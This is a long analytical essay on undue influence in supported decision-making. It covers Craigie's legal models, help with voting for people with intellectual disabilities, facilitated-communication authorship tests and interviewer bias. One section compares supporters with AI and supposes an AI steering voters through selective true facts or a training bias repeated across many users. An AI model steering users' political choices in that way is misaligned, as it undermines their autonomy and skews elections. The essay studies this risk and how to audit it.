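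This fifth model, which combines an overborne will with vulnerability, can cover subtle domination that a list of threats and lies would leave out. It could also let a court override the wishes of a father who knows his son is difficult and wants to live with him anyway. Craigie doubts that the idea of vulnerability adds anything useful. The overborne-will test already takes account of illness and close relationships, and calling people vulnerable may encourage judges to assume that disabled people are easily led.

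### Keeping the discussion open

Craigie's own model starts from the Code of Practice for the Mental Capacity Act, which tells people helping with a decision not to use "undue pressure". The Code suggests that this might include any attempt to influence the decision, which would rule out almost all help. It dates from 2007. The government consulted on a new draft in 2022 but didn't take it forward, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. In an October 2025 announcement quoted in *Update on LPS and revised Code*, the government promised another consultation in the first half of 2026, to inform a revised Code reflecting case law and good practice since 2007.

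To give the phrase a workable meaning, Craigie adapts the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of discursive control. On her account, a supporter's influence is undue if it limits either of two things:

- the person's ability to respond to features that the options already had;
- the discussion that she and the supporter can have about those features.

A supporter may therefore point out likely consequences, ask how they affect what the person values, and help her become better at deciding. The supporter may not add threats, incentives or emotional leverage. The tattoo group clearly fails this test, because the woman could have refused a tattoo and kept her friends if they hadn't made it a condition of friendship.

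Under the model, a helper would have limited Ana's ability to respond to the second fact about bus fares by carrying on when she was too tired to take it in, but not by letting her discount it after thinking it over. But the model doesn't specify how many features of the options a helper may leave out.

Craigie suggests that even saying "My advice would be..." without being asked might constrain the discussion. That is a sensible warning to supporters, but cancelling a contract for that reason would be drastic, and she acknowledges that the model might let courts set aside too many decisions.

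She concludes that three of the six might suit supported decision-making: the overborne will, inference and discursive control. She doesn't choose among them, because the choice depends partly on whether supporters or the state poses the greater threat to disabled people's freedom. A narrow test leaves people exposed to undue influence from their supporters, and a broad one allows courts to undo decisions that people really did make.

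### Should a supporter challenge anyone?

Even when no court is involved, organisations that advise supporters disagree about how much influence is proper. Scope, in Victoria, Australia, tells support workers to be neutral. They should not influence someone toward a decision because of their own beliefs or because it is the one they would make, and a worker who can't avoid influencing the person should find someone else to provide the support. People First, a Scottish advocacy organisation, says good support will challenge the person but must never take away their right to decide.

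Suppose a man wants to borrow money for a motorbike. A worker following Scope's guidance might explain the repayments and ask what he wants to do. A worker following People First's guidance might also ask how he would pay the rent and whether he remembers how he felt about his last loan. The first worker, who stays neutral, is less likely to take over the decision, but the second, who challenges the man, is more likely to prevent a mistake he himself would regret.

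Scope's warning about a worker's own beliefs resembles the aim test, and a conscientious worker could follow it. The instruction to step aside is harder to follow, because any replacement would also influence the person to some degree.

In Craigie's account, strict non-interference protects disabled people from being managed by others, which the Convention was meant to stop, but it also gives them less help than others get. If anyone else asked a friend for help with a loan or a decision about contraception, we would expect the friend to offer more than clear information and a promise to respect the answer. Non-interference may also leave someone with a poor memory to struggle with a difficulty that support could have reduced.

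Some scholars would reply that supporters are too quick to see a difficulty. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake point out that researchers have a limited understanding of human decision-making and that it may depend less on logic than people used to think. Advocates of neurodiversity might add that an unusual way of deciding can be part of who someone is. These are good reasons not to correct a person's style of thinking, but weaker reasons to withhold a reminder from a man who would want one.

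The dilemma is easier to resolve if bad support and undue influence have different thresholds. Ryan Morgan and James Devenney found such a gap in medicine, where professional guidance forbids any pressure on patients but the courts uphold consent given under considerable pressure. They regard the gap as a flaw, but it could be useful for supported decisions. A code could hold supporters to a demanding standard and penalise those who fall short, without cancelling the disabled person's decision each time.

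### Deciding without a definition

Because no test identifies undue influence reliably, the law also tries to make it less likely. In the *Etridge* cases, the House of Lords decided that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if nothing looks wrong. The bank should write to her directly and ask her to name a solicitor. The solicitor has to meet her without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. The solicitor also has to tell her that the choice is hers alone and check that she wants to go ahead.

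The solicitor doesn't have to approve of the decision. If he thinks it unwise he should tell her why, but she may still sign, and he should refuse to act only in exceptional cases where someone is obviously wronging her. He also doesn't have to certify that she is free of undue influence. Lord Nicholls thought the questions needed to establish this would outrage many wives and still not settle the matter, because solicitors can't find out what couples say to each other at home.

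Independent advice falls far short of guaranteeing a free decision. Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another person's influence. The wives' lawyers called the existing system a charade because the advice was often perfunctory. The House of Lords responded by specifying what solicitors must cover, but it let a wife's solicitor also act for her husband, mainly to save money.

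The remaining safeguard is review. The UN committee wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring a person's wishes, and the person to be able to end the arrangement at any time. Courts can also set aside a transaction afterwards, such as a guarantee or a gift, but they cannot restore the opinion someone held before a helper changed it.

Undue influence is especially difficult to review in wills because the testator, the main witness, is dead. In England and Wales, anyone who challenges a will on this ground has to prove it, without the inference that *Etridge* allows for contracts and gifts. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), from the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms, argues that this is too hard because the pressure usually happens in private. It proposes that courts be able to infer undue influence when there are reasonable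 grounds to suspect it. Courts would have to consider the relationship, the suspected person's part in making the will, and the surrounding circumstances. Whoever wanted to uphold the will would then have to show that it probably reflected the testator's own freely formed intentions.

In June 2026 the minister for courts told Parliament that the government was still considering the report, according to Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026). The change would help families who suspect a relative or carer of undue influence but can't prove it. It would also shift the burden of missing evidence to the person they suspect, so an honest carer who was often alone with the testator might lose a gift because she has no witness either.

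## Supported voting in practice, and how far it resembles help from AI

Unlike a contested will, a supported vote can't be examined afterwards, because the ballot is secret and the conversations behind it usually leave no record. Any protection against steering therefore has to come from the way supporters help. Their work is also one of the closest human comparisons with political help from AI, because a supporter usually knows far more than the voter but is supposed to let her decide.

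### From the first conversation to the ballot

*I Can Vote* (Despott, 2018), a guide from the disability organisation Inclusion Melbourne, describes the steps towards voting: learning that you have a say at all, learning about politics, enrolling, choosing a candidate and casting a ballot. Suppose a supporter is helping Leo, a Melbourne man with an intellectual disability who takes the train to work and has never voted.

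She first has to raise the subject. Despott suggests pointing out, when the two of them are out together, how politics affects things the person already knows, such as roads, hospitals and public transport. If Leo's first lesson in politics is about trains, he may judge the parties by their plans for trains, when a lesson about disability services might have led him to judge them by that instead. Saying nothing also has an effect, since Leo may then never vote.

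Next she explains the parties. Despott recommends reading the policies of a few parties together, then some others a week or two later, covering a wide range over several months. This suits someone who would struggle with ten parties at once, but the supporter has to choose which come first, and Leo may settle on one before he hears about the rest. Putting policies into plain language gives her even more influence. "They will lower taxes" and "they will have less money for trains" might both be fair summaries of the same policy. If Leo doesn't read well, he can't easily check either against the original.

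Then she tries to find out what matters to him. Asking what he would change about his day leaves the answer open, whereas asking whether he would like more trains invites a yes, even from someone who cares more about something else.

After that, she helps him see which candidates offer what he wants. Suppose Leo says getting to work is too hard, and one party promises more frequent trains while another promises cheaper fares. If the supporter tells him the first party suits him better, she has made a judgement about transport policy for him, though both may think she has only matched his wishes to a party.

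The last step is filling in the ballot, on which Australian voters number candidates in order of preference. Some ballots list dozens of candidates. Leo may have a clear first choice and no opinion about the others, so whoever helps him number the rest may end up deciding their order.

Despott also suggests study groups in which three or four people with intellectual disabilities and four or five supporters meet every fortnight for three to six months before an election. If the supporters disagree, Leo hears several accounts, and no single supporter's habits determine where the discussion goes. But the supporters outnumber the voters, so if they all agree, he may find it hard to disagree with them.

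### The rule that help must be impartial

According to the Carter Center's summary of a handbook from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, help with voting must be impartial and may come from a trusted person whom the voter chooses. These provisions can conflict, because the person a voter trusts most is often a parent with firm political views.

*Promote the Vote*, a guide from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), says that to be impartial, professionals should recognise and address their own political bias and must never hint at how someone should vote. At a polling station they may read out and explain the options and even mark the paper for the voter, but the choice has to be the voter's. These rules mainly prohibit trying to get someone to vote a particular way. A social worker could obey all of them and still bias her help by introducing the same party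 first to everyone she visits.

The guide is inconsistent about whether social workers may reveal their own politics. It forbids them to share their views on voting, because this might confuse or influence people, but elsewhere it invites those who feel comfortable to discuss whom they vote for, so that people can learn from one another. Keeping quiet protects a voter who would copy the social worker, while speaking openly lets a more independent voter take the social worker's bias into account. A social worker can't do both with the same person, and the guide doesn't explain how to choose.

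BASW is clearer that nobody should judge a voter's reasons. Liking the colour of a candidate's tie is as good a reason as many. This stops social workers from correcting choices they dislike, and it holds disabled voters to no higher standard than anyone else. It also makes a supporter's influence hard to detect from the voter's reasons, since "Mum likes him" is as acceptable as any other reason.

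### What supporters feared and what voters described

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Strategies to Support People with Intellectual Disabilities to Participate in Voting* (Bigby, Tipping and colleagues, 2019), a study by La Trobe University researchers for the Victorian Electoral Commission. The researchers surveyed disability staff, held focus groups with disabled people, and evaluated a training programme.

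The 102 staff who completed the survey overwhelmingly supported the right to vote. More than half also thought that people with intellectual disabilities, whatever their level of impairment, were at risk of undue influence over whom to vote for. Of the 63 who worked directly with disabled people, only 22 had ever helped anyone vote, and 16 had received guidance on it from their employer.

A few comments suggest that fear of influencing votes kept some of the others from helping. One respondent explained that no residents with profound disabilities in their service voted, partly because a carer would have to vote for them, with "the risk of undue influence". But we can't tell from the survey how common this fear was, because it was not among the 23 possible barriers to voting that staff rated. Organisations that had done nothing about voting mostly blamed a lack of money or time, or uncertainty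 about how to help.

Some support workers also doubted that their clients were able to vote. Despott (2017) reports in *Electoral Inclusion* that when people in one British residential service received plain-language voting instructions before the 2005 election, several support workers complained that this violated their clients' rights by forcing them to do something beyond their abilities. They worried about burdening their clients rather than influencing them, but that worry could just as easily have led them to give no help.

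The training programme tested whether guidance made a difference. In the months before Victoria's November 2018 election, an officer from the electoral commission trained staff at two disability organisations and helped to run mock elections. Among staff surveyed both before and after, the number who said their employer gave guidance on supporting voters rose from one to 16. But their confidence didn't rise, and some were still unsure where practical help ended and deciding for someone began. The number who had helped anyone with voting, apart from enrolment, rose from two to three.

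Of the 47 disabled people surveyed both times, 21 had voted before the programme and 24 afterwards. An increase of three could easily be due to chance, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether those three would have voted anyway.

The survey data also suggest that researchers heard from the wrong people about influence. Before the programme, 19 of the 21 voters had received help from a parent, and only one from a support worker. Bigby and colleagues invited family members to take the survey, but none completed it, so the study recorded the fears of staff but not of parents.

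Eight focus groups, in which 45 people discussed politics and voting, give some idea of what parents did. Supporters clearly influenced how participants voted. One participant described a father who grabbed the voter's forearm and warned against taking anything from a party whose leader he hated. The voter said they agreed with him. Another voter's mother told them which boxes to tick and in what order. A third voter listened while their mother read out the parties' plans, then ranked the parties by whether each supported Australia's disability insurance scheme.

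The first of those three parents had an obvious aim, although the voter may have shared his opinion already. The second seems to have made the decision herself. The third left the ranking to the voter, and any influence she had came from what she chose to read. The researchers' survey can't separate such cases, because one of its categories, "telling/showing how to vote", could mean either explaining how to number the boxes or naming a candidate.

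Nobody in the groups objected to a supporter's influence. That is some evidence that people valued the help, but it doesn't show that they weren't steered. People may not have complained about a parent's influence because they had come to agree with the parent or because they depended on them. Bigby and colleagues also point out that parents shape the political opinions of the general population. The study did not compare disabled voters with other voters, so it can't show whether disabled voters are influenced more.

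British evidence is similar. Manktelow, Chadwick and colleagues (2023), in *The perspectives of people with intellectual disabilities on their experience of voting*, interviewed 20 people about the 2017 and 2019 general elections. Most had received support, usually from relatives or the staff of an advocacy group. Supporters most often explained election information, but some people also got advice about whom to choose. One person recalled supporters going through "which parties would make the best leaders".

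Almost everyone who had received support rated it well. Most people said they had voted because of their opinions of policies or parties, and fewer mentioned conversations with family, friends or staff. But some of those opinions may have come from conversations, and the interviews can't show which did. A few people preferred to go without help, for reasons that included having more time to think without the pressure of someone beside them.

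The interviews also show what can happen without enough help. One person went to vote, had no idea whom to pick and walked out. Another said they didn't vote because they had lost a support worker. A supporter who stays away for fear of influencing someone may therefore decide whether that person votes at all. Despott reports a 2005 British finding that people with intellectual disabilities who lived with another voter were 3.6 times more likely to have voted than those who didn't. Households differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that living with a voter was the cause.

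None of these studies measured how far supporters changed anyone's choice. To do that, researchers would need to know what a voter thought before the help, or compare similar voters who received different help. In BASW's campaign, social workers in Bradford have visited more than 200 supported-living homes. Their audit form records who registered, who voted and what practical help they had, but not whether the choice was their own.

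Mock elections would be a good way to fill this gap without interfering with a real ballot. Researchers could randomly vary which supporter explained the parties and which party came first, then compare the votes. If people's choices depended on the supporter, this would show that supporters influence votes. If the choices also consistently followed the supporter's own politics, it would show the direction of that influence.

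### Openness to influence as a reason to take away the vote

A more drastic response to the danger of influence is to bar the person from voting. A Spanish court did this to M., a young woman with an intellectual disability. Just before M. turned 18, her mother applied to extend her guardianship but asked the court to leave M.'s right to vote intact. According to Strasbourg Observers (2021), the judge removed it anyway, finding that M. was very easily influenced and unaware of the consequences of voting.

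M.'s mother took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. *Voting, discrimination and legal capacity*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reports her argument that it was an "impossible chimera" to limit the right to vote by assessing someone's ability to think freely. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), the court found no violation of the right to free elections and no discrimination. It considered the exclusion justified because the Spanish courts had assessed M. thoroughly and individually.

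The case is weak support for denying the vote to someone who can decide but whom others easily sway. The finding about influence came from the Spanish judge, who combined it with a finding about M.'s understanding. The Strasbourg court accepted an aim that concerns a person's ability to decide. As quoted in ECHRCaseLaw's *Disenfranchisement of mentally disabled woman was proportionate*, the aim was that people taking part in public affairs should be able to assess the consequences of their decisions and make "conscious and judicious" ones.

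A test based only on openness to influence would also be hard to limit to disabled people. Many voters without disabilities choose a candidate because the name comes first on the ballot, and no state tests them for this.

The judgment also conflicts with the guidance that the Carter Center summarises, which rejects restrictions on voting because of disability even after an individual assessment. Spain had already abolished these restrictions in a 2018 reform, and M. regained her vote, as Strasbourg Observers notes. Euronews' *Spain's new voters* (2019) reports that 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities gained the vote. One of them, Eduardo Sanchez, had lost his vote in the late 1990s after his family asked for parental authority to protect him better.

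### Voting for someone or with them

Restoring people's right to vote doesn't settle how to help those who can't form a political preference unaided. Khorasanee and Carter reject Nussbaum's proposal that a guardian should vote in such a person's interests. They prefer that the person and an aide work out the vote together.

They argue that a person's interests rarely point to one party. One guardian might vote for more spending on disability services. Another might prefer tax cuts, expecting economic growth to benefit everyone, and a third might like the spending plans but distrust the party promising them. All three could be sincerely trying to serve the person's interests. A less scrupulous guardian could use the person's vote as a second vote for her own.

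Nussbaum replies that many people vote badly, sometimes under someone else's influence, and are still allowed to vote. Khorasanee and Carter answer that someone who votes badly without help has still decided for herself, whereas a guardian can both decide badly and fail to consider the person they represent. They argue that even a good guardian would leave that person with a lower status, just as a wise monarch might weigh all subjects' interests equally without making them the monarch's equals. Because one vote in a large election hardly affects anyone's material interests, they think the right to vote is mainly a right to influence politics on equal terms.

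They describe three ways in which an aide could help to form a political view:

- An expert aide explains politics to someone who has likes and concerns but can't arrange them into a political view. The aide also interprets what those likes imply.
- A Socratic aide asks questions to help someone who has preferences but struggles to weigh them against each other.
- A deliberative aide exchanges arguments with someone who has clear values but needs help applying them to politics. A person with Alzheimer's disease, for example, may forget what the candidates propose.

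The expert has the most opportunity to steer. As the impairment becomes more severe, the aide has to interpret more and advise less, and the person is less able to correct a mistake. The deliberative aide can also steer, but does so openly, and Khorasanee and Carter insist that the purpose is to find out how the person's values apply, not to win the argument.

They would not let a carer act as the aide. A carer's duty is to protect the person's interests, if necessary by overruling her, while the aide has to help her reach a decision even if the aide finds it harmful or offensive. Someone who relies on a carer every day may also hide a disagreement to avoid conflict. Practice is far from this ideal, since relatives gave most of the help in the field studies. Replacing them with professionals would be expensive, and some people would probably lose their only supporter.

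Khorasanee and Carter also want aides to keep written notes and video recordings, with inspectors making spot checks. In their most demanding version, several aides would each work with the person in private and then vote among themselves on whom she would choose. This would be a test of the aides as well as a safeguard, because if they named different candidates, at least some of them must have misread or influenced her. Agreement would be less informative, because the same carers and relatives would brief all the aides at the start and could pass on the same mistake.

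The two authors concede that they may not be able to remove an aide's influence entirely. They also accept that guardianship might be appropriate for people who can't respond to prompts at all, though they don't argue for it. The ability to respond seems the right place to draw the line. A jointly formed vote is better than a guardian's when the person can react to the aide's suggestions, because her reactions can show that the aide is wrong about what she wants. Without any reactions, the aide would be voting as a guardian while presenting the vote as the person's own.

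### How an AI differs from a supporter

A person who asks an AI about an election goes through many of the same steps as Leo. The California voter who used Claude already knew what mattered to him, but he relied on Claude for the later steps, and Claude chose what to mention, as a supporter does. Supported voting is therefore a good guide to the steps at which an AI could steer someone.

People can depend on an AI as well as on a human supporter, but in different ways. A disabled voter may depend on her supporter for meals and transport, which gives her a practical reason not to disagree. Most people can contradict an AI without losing anything, but they may depend on it more for information if they stop consulting other sources.

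A bigger difference is that there are many supporters, and they are largely independent of one another. Suppose 10,000 voters each have their own supporter, whose habits make the voter five percentage points more likely to vote for one of two parties. If each supporter is equally likely to favour either party, the effects almost cancel out, and the typical net shift is about 0.05 × √10,000, or five votes. If all 10,000 use a single AI with a bias of the same size, the effects all favour the same party, and the shift is 0.05 × 10,000, or 500 votes.

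Real supporters are less independent than this, because people who work in the same service or live in the same town often share opinions. If 60% of the supporters favoured one party, the net shift would be 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500, or 100 votes. Even when shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the election result, each voter's chance of choosing a party still moves by five points in all of these cases.

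Supporters also use the same hospitals as the voter, live under the same government, and usually know from experience what it is like to be ignored or to worry about money. This helps them understand what a voter means, and it gives relatives and neighbours some chance of noticing when they have misunderstood. Living in the same society also gives supporters a stake in the result, which an AI may not have. An AI with no preference between the parties could still have a bias from its training, and might lack the experience that would help it recognise a misunderstanding.

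Finally, supporters are no more persuasive than other people. The mother who dictated the order of the boxes could rely on her position in the family instead of clever arguments. A rule against sharing opinions or applying pressure removes much of such a person's power. It would be less effective at restraining an AI that was unusually good at predicting how people respond, because that AI could influence them through its choice of true facts and examples without stating a view.

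An AI is easier to supervise than a human aide in one respect. Researchers can give it the same question thousands of times, vary the user's stated politics, and compare the answers, whereas nobody can repeat Leo's conversation with a different opening to see whether he ends up supporting another party. Researchers can also keep a full transcript, which is what Khorasanee and Carter hope to get from video recordings of aides.

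### Parents, children and ants

A parent's influence on a child partly resembles help from an AI, because the parent knows more and shapes the child's values as well as plans. A parent who knows a child well can also often get agreement just by choosing when and how to ask, so the agreement is poor evidence that the child decided freely. But people accept that parents may overrule a child for the child's own good, whereas someone supporting an adult's political decisions has no such authority. Children also grow up, meet other adults and can reject what their parents taught them, while the gap between a person and an AI may widen over time.

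Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a much wider gap between helper and helped. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their wishes, with the humans standing in for a superintelligent AI. In one scenario, the humans are allowed to inform the ants but not to act for them. The humans eventually manage to tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a deadly fungus.

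In another scenario, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It concludes that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that this question has a meaningful answer, because ants that could understand such a choice would have to be very different from actual ants.

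The council resembles Khorasanee and Carter's panel of aides, but an important difference is that a voter, unlike the ants, can respond. If the council stopped trying to interpret the ants and simply maximised their pleasure, it would be closer to Nussbaum's guardians. Conitzer thinks its decision would then depend more on its own idea of what is good for ants than on what the ants wanted.

Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers may have a less extreme AI in mind, perhaps one whose reasoning people could follow with enough time and help. He sees no strong reason to assume that AI will stop there. Supported voting remains a useful model as long as people can still follow the AI's reasoning. Leo may need several evenings to understand what a party would do about trains, but his supporter can explain it, ask him what he thinks and find out that she has misunderstood him, none of which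 the humans in Conitzer's story can do with the ants.

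## Studies of human helpers who tried to stay neutral

A helper can find out that she has misunderstood someone only if the answers she hears are his own. Researchers have checked whose answers they were when helpers sincerely tried to avoid influencing them. Some helpers turned out to be writing the answers themselves. Others let the person choose his words but encouraged some of them more than others. People who design voting quizzes and medical leaflets choose what a person gets to consider, even though they never meet him.

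### Facilitators at the keyboard

Facilitated communication is a technique for people with autism or other disabilities who speak little or not at all. A facilitator supports the person's hand or arm while they point to letters on a keyboard. The touch was supposed to steady the person's movements. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* explains that the original plan was to withdraw this support as the person improved. Facilitators were told not to influence the message. With their help, people who had never said a word seemed to type sentences and even long reports.

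If a disabled person is really the one typing in facilitated communication, they should be able to tell the facilitator something the facilitator doesn't know. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested this in 1993 at the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady, New York, and fully expected to find some evidence that the messages were genuine. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the technique, describes the study. The researchers paired 12 people with autism, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations this way, with nine facilitators who firmly believed in the technique. A screen let them show the two members of a pair different pictures. Over 180 trials, no pair clearly named a picture that only the disabled person had seen. When the pictures differed, the only correct names they typed were for the facilitator's picture.

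Supporters of facilitated communication objected that controlled tests make people anxious, and that some people with autism struggle to find an exact word on demand. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, designed a test to address these objections. They studied all 11 pupils who regularly used the technique in the schools of a Finnish city of about 200,000 people, so they could not have picked only the cases most likely to fail. The school speech therapist, who already knew the pupils, ran the sessions. Facilitators closed their eyes instead of sitting behind a screen, and rough spellings counted as correct.

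The pairs got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitator knew the answer, and 3 of 190 right or partly right when the facilitator didn't. One part of the test used nearly the same objects in both conditions. The pairs named 83% of them when the facilitator could see and 2% when she couldn't, so the difficulty of the items doesn't explain the gap.

The wrong answers also showed that the words came from the facilitator. In one task, a pupil saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit, while the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". No pupil's answer mentioned a rabbit, but four mentioned a girl, including "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". In another task, the researcher secretly turned the keyboard face down while the facilitator's eyes were closed. Two pupils turned it back over, and the rest kept typing on the blank surface.

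The technique also hid abilities that some pupils had. One girl, typing alone, described a picture of a teddy bear eating honey, and her only error was a missing space between two words. With a facilitator who hadn't seen the picture, she typed nonsense. Facilitated typing had led the school staff to regard six of the 11 pupils as intellectually normal or even superior, so nobody there had a reason to check.

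This goes further than any influence on Ana or Leo. The facilitator substitutes her own opinion for the person's, which doesn't change, and everyone, including her, mistakes hers for the person's. In terms of the four senses of steering, she bypasses the person's judgement completely without having any aim.

### Other checks on facilitators

Researchers have tried several safeguards besides blind tests. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same critical website, summarises dozens of experiments. In one, a mechanical support replaced the facilitator's hand, and none of the six participants could type with it. In another, sensors showed that a facilitator was applying force around the correct key.

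Changing the facilitator is also a useful check if the new one doesn't know the case. Siegel (1995) tested two young people whose typed messages had accused family members of abuse. With independent facilitators who didn't know the case, their answers were essentially random, and the charges against the families were dropped. The new facilitators still believed that the children were communicating as well as expected, so their confidence was no evidence that the messages were the children's own.

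For the same reason, Khorasanee and Carter's panel of aides would be a stronger check on a supported vote if each aide knew something different, or if the voter had learned something no aide knew.

*Facilitated communication and authorship*, a 2014 review, found unequivocal evidence that facilitators control the messages typed in facilitated communication. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) looked for anything that might overturn this. It found 18 new papers, none of which tested who wrote the messages. Three of them analysed the messages as the views of disabled people without first checking who had written them.

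The best evidence against the view that every user is always passive comes from writing style. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* reports that texts written through facilitated communication generally carry two linguistic imprints, one from the user and one from the facilitator. It concludes that the facilitator shapes the text rather than wholly constructing it. But it also acknowledges that style can't show who supplied the content, and a facilitator might write differently for each user because she imagines them speaking differently. A blind test would distinguish these explanations, and for twenty years the results of blind tests have been unfavorable to the technique.

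In newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds the letter board and doesn't touch the person's hand. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026) looked for studies that could show who writes the messages and found none. Nobody has therefore ruled out that the helpers write them, though the lack of studies isn't evidence that they do. PhillyVoice's *MAHA's treatments for autism* (2026) reports that the founders of both methods have declined the kind of test that discredited facilitated communication. A young woman who uses assisted spelling told the outlet that demands for such tests disrespect disabled people.

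The best-known evidence for the newer methods is a 2020 eye-tracking study. Its author says it shows users spelling their own thoughts, but the study is contentious, according to The Transmitter. A user's gaze may reach a letter before the finger does, yet a cue from the person holding the board could guide both. A journal was also due to publish a test in which users passed on information, until a mother who had acted as her son's facilitator withdrew her consent.

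The complaint that testing is disrespectful is understandable, since few people would like to prove that their words are their own before anyone listened. But if a helper is the author, skipping the test means ignoring the disabled person while appearing to listen. One mother acknowledged to PhillyVoice that whoever holds the board could be steering her son's words. When she stopped prompting him or put the board down, he often got lost.

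### How a helper can write without knowing it

A facilitator can compose whole sentences and sincerely credit another person with them, though this is hard to believe. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) compare facilitators to the owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. The owner leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when the horse had tapped enough times. He denied doing this even after an investigator explained it to him.

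Wegner and colleagues studied separately why the helper's knowledge gets into the answers and why she credits the answers to someone else. For the first question, they asked 64 Harvard students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Some were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and others were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. Random answers would be right half the time, but the students got 82% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones right. They partly noticed this, guessing that they had got 70% right overall when they had got 74%.

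Telling people more about randomness helped somewhat. After a discussion and advice to flip a coin in their heads, 16 other students got 64% of the easy questions right, still well above their 48% on the hard ones. A chance to win $50 for the most random answers made no detectable difference to how often students were right, but it made them more confident that they had answered randomly. Students who could win the prize estimated that 52% of their answers were correct, when 64% were. The estimates of students without the prize were about accurate. A strong motive to be neutral may therefore make a helper more confident that she is neutral without making her more neutral.

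To study the second part, the researchers asked students to act as facilitators. Each student put two fingers on keys marked yes and no, and a partner rested two fingers on top. The student had to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and heard no questions, so the partner had no real influence on the answers. Afterwards the students estimated how much of the influence had come from the partner.

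| Situation | Easy questions answered correctly | Influence credited to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment with touch (19 students) | 87% | 36% |
| After a film promoting the technique | About 82% | 41% |
| After a film debunking it | About 82% | 24% |
| Later experiment, fingers touching | 92% | 43% |
| Later experiment, no touch, only empathy | 94% | 32% |

Which film the students saw clearly affected whom they credited, but had no detectable effect on how often they answered correctly. Students who saw the promotional film were also more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before they answered. In every experiment with a partner, the amount of credit students gave the partner was unrelated to how many easy questions they got right.

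The researchers' explanation is that people infer from the situation whether they caused an action, rather than knowing it directly. If another person could plausibly have been the source, they give that person some of the credit, even when they themselves thought of the right answer first. On this account, a facilitator can credit her own answers to the person she is helping, without any trance or split in her mind, if she knows what he would probably say and believes he could be saying it.

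Students may have answered correctly partly because they reasonably assumed that the partner knew how many sides a triangle has, and those who assumed this more strongly did answer more questions correctly. But sensible guesses on someone's behalf are a risk with a real helper too, because they look like understanding. The experiments used factual questions with one-word answers and a silent partner, so they can't show how often supporters make the same mistake when they listen to a voter who can speak and has a chance to correct them.

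The experiments suggest that warning helpers is a weak safeguard. A supporter who has learned that helpers can unknowingly author other people's answers may claim less certainty about what a voter wants, but still give the same answers. A blind check works better because it doesn't rely on her noticing her own influence. In supported voting, for instance, someone else could privately show the voter a leaflet from one of two parties, and the supporter could then help him explain what he had read. If she couldn't tell from their conversation which leaflet he had seen, her account of his political views would deserve little trust.

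### Questions that invite a yes

People who can answer for themselves may still give the answer a question suggests. Psychologists use the term "acquiescence" for the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. In the early 1980s, Carol Sigelman and colleagues studied it by asking people with intellectual disabilities pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were usually happy and, later, whether they were usually sad. Many said yes to both. The tendency was stronger in people with lower IQs, and the researchers concluded that answers to yes-or-no questions were generally suspect.

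Suppose interviewers ask 100 people whether the city needs more trains. Forty of them say yes to any question, and the other 60 have real opinions and split evenly. The interviewers will count 40 + 30 = 70 people in favour. If they instead ask whether the city already has enough trains, they will also count 70 people who say yes. The interviewers' choice of question therefore determines which view appears to have a large majority. If they ask everyone both questions, they will see that 40 people contradicted themselves.

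Reversed questions are therefore good at detecting contradictory answers, but they don't correct them. The interviewers would know that 40 people had contradicted themselves, but not what those people thought about trains. They might also be tempted to discard the 40 answers, which would exclude the views of the people who most need help.

A research summary on Behaviorist Book Club reports that acquiescence is stronger when a high-status interviewer questions a low-status person, and that either/or questions reduce it. For example, "Would you like more trains or cheaper fares?" can't be answered with a yes. But people tend to pick the option they hear last. Adding a picture of each option reduces this tendency and helps more people respond.

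Pictures also make questions easier to answer. In interviews with children and adults in institutions and children living in the community, Sigelman's group found that people gave the most appropriate responses to yes-or-no questions and to questions with a choice of pictures. Spoken either/or questions were harder, and open-ended questions were among the hardest. An interviewer who avoids yes-or-no questions to reduce bias may therefore get fewer usable answers unless she has pictures. Following the advice to ask someone open questions about what matters to him leaves his answer free, but he may not be able to give one.

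In all of these formats, the interviewer still picks the options. A person can't point to a safer street if the only pictures are of a train and a cheap ticket. This research therefore covers how to get an honest answer to a question, but not how to choose the right question.

### Therapists and counsellors who reward some answers

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed non-directive therapy, thought that a therapist should offer empathy and warmth without conditions and let the client find the direction. A therapist who did this perfectly would be equally warm whatever the client said. Charles Truax tested this in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), using recordings of one long, successful course of therapy with Rogers.

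Clinical psychologists rated excerpts for how empathic, warm or directive Rogers was, and for nine kinds of behaviour by the client. Rogers's manner varied with five of the nine. For example, he tended to respond more favourably when the client showed insight or expressed himself in a style like Rogers's own. Truax reasoned that if warmth works as a reward, the client should come to do more of whatever Rogers responded to warmly. Over the course of therapy, four of the five kinds of behaviour linked to Rogers's manner changed as predicted, and three of the other four didn't change.

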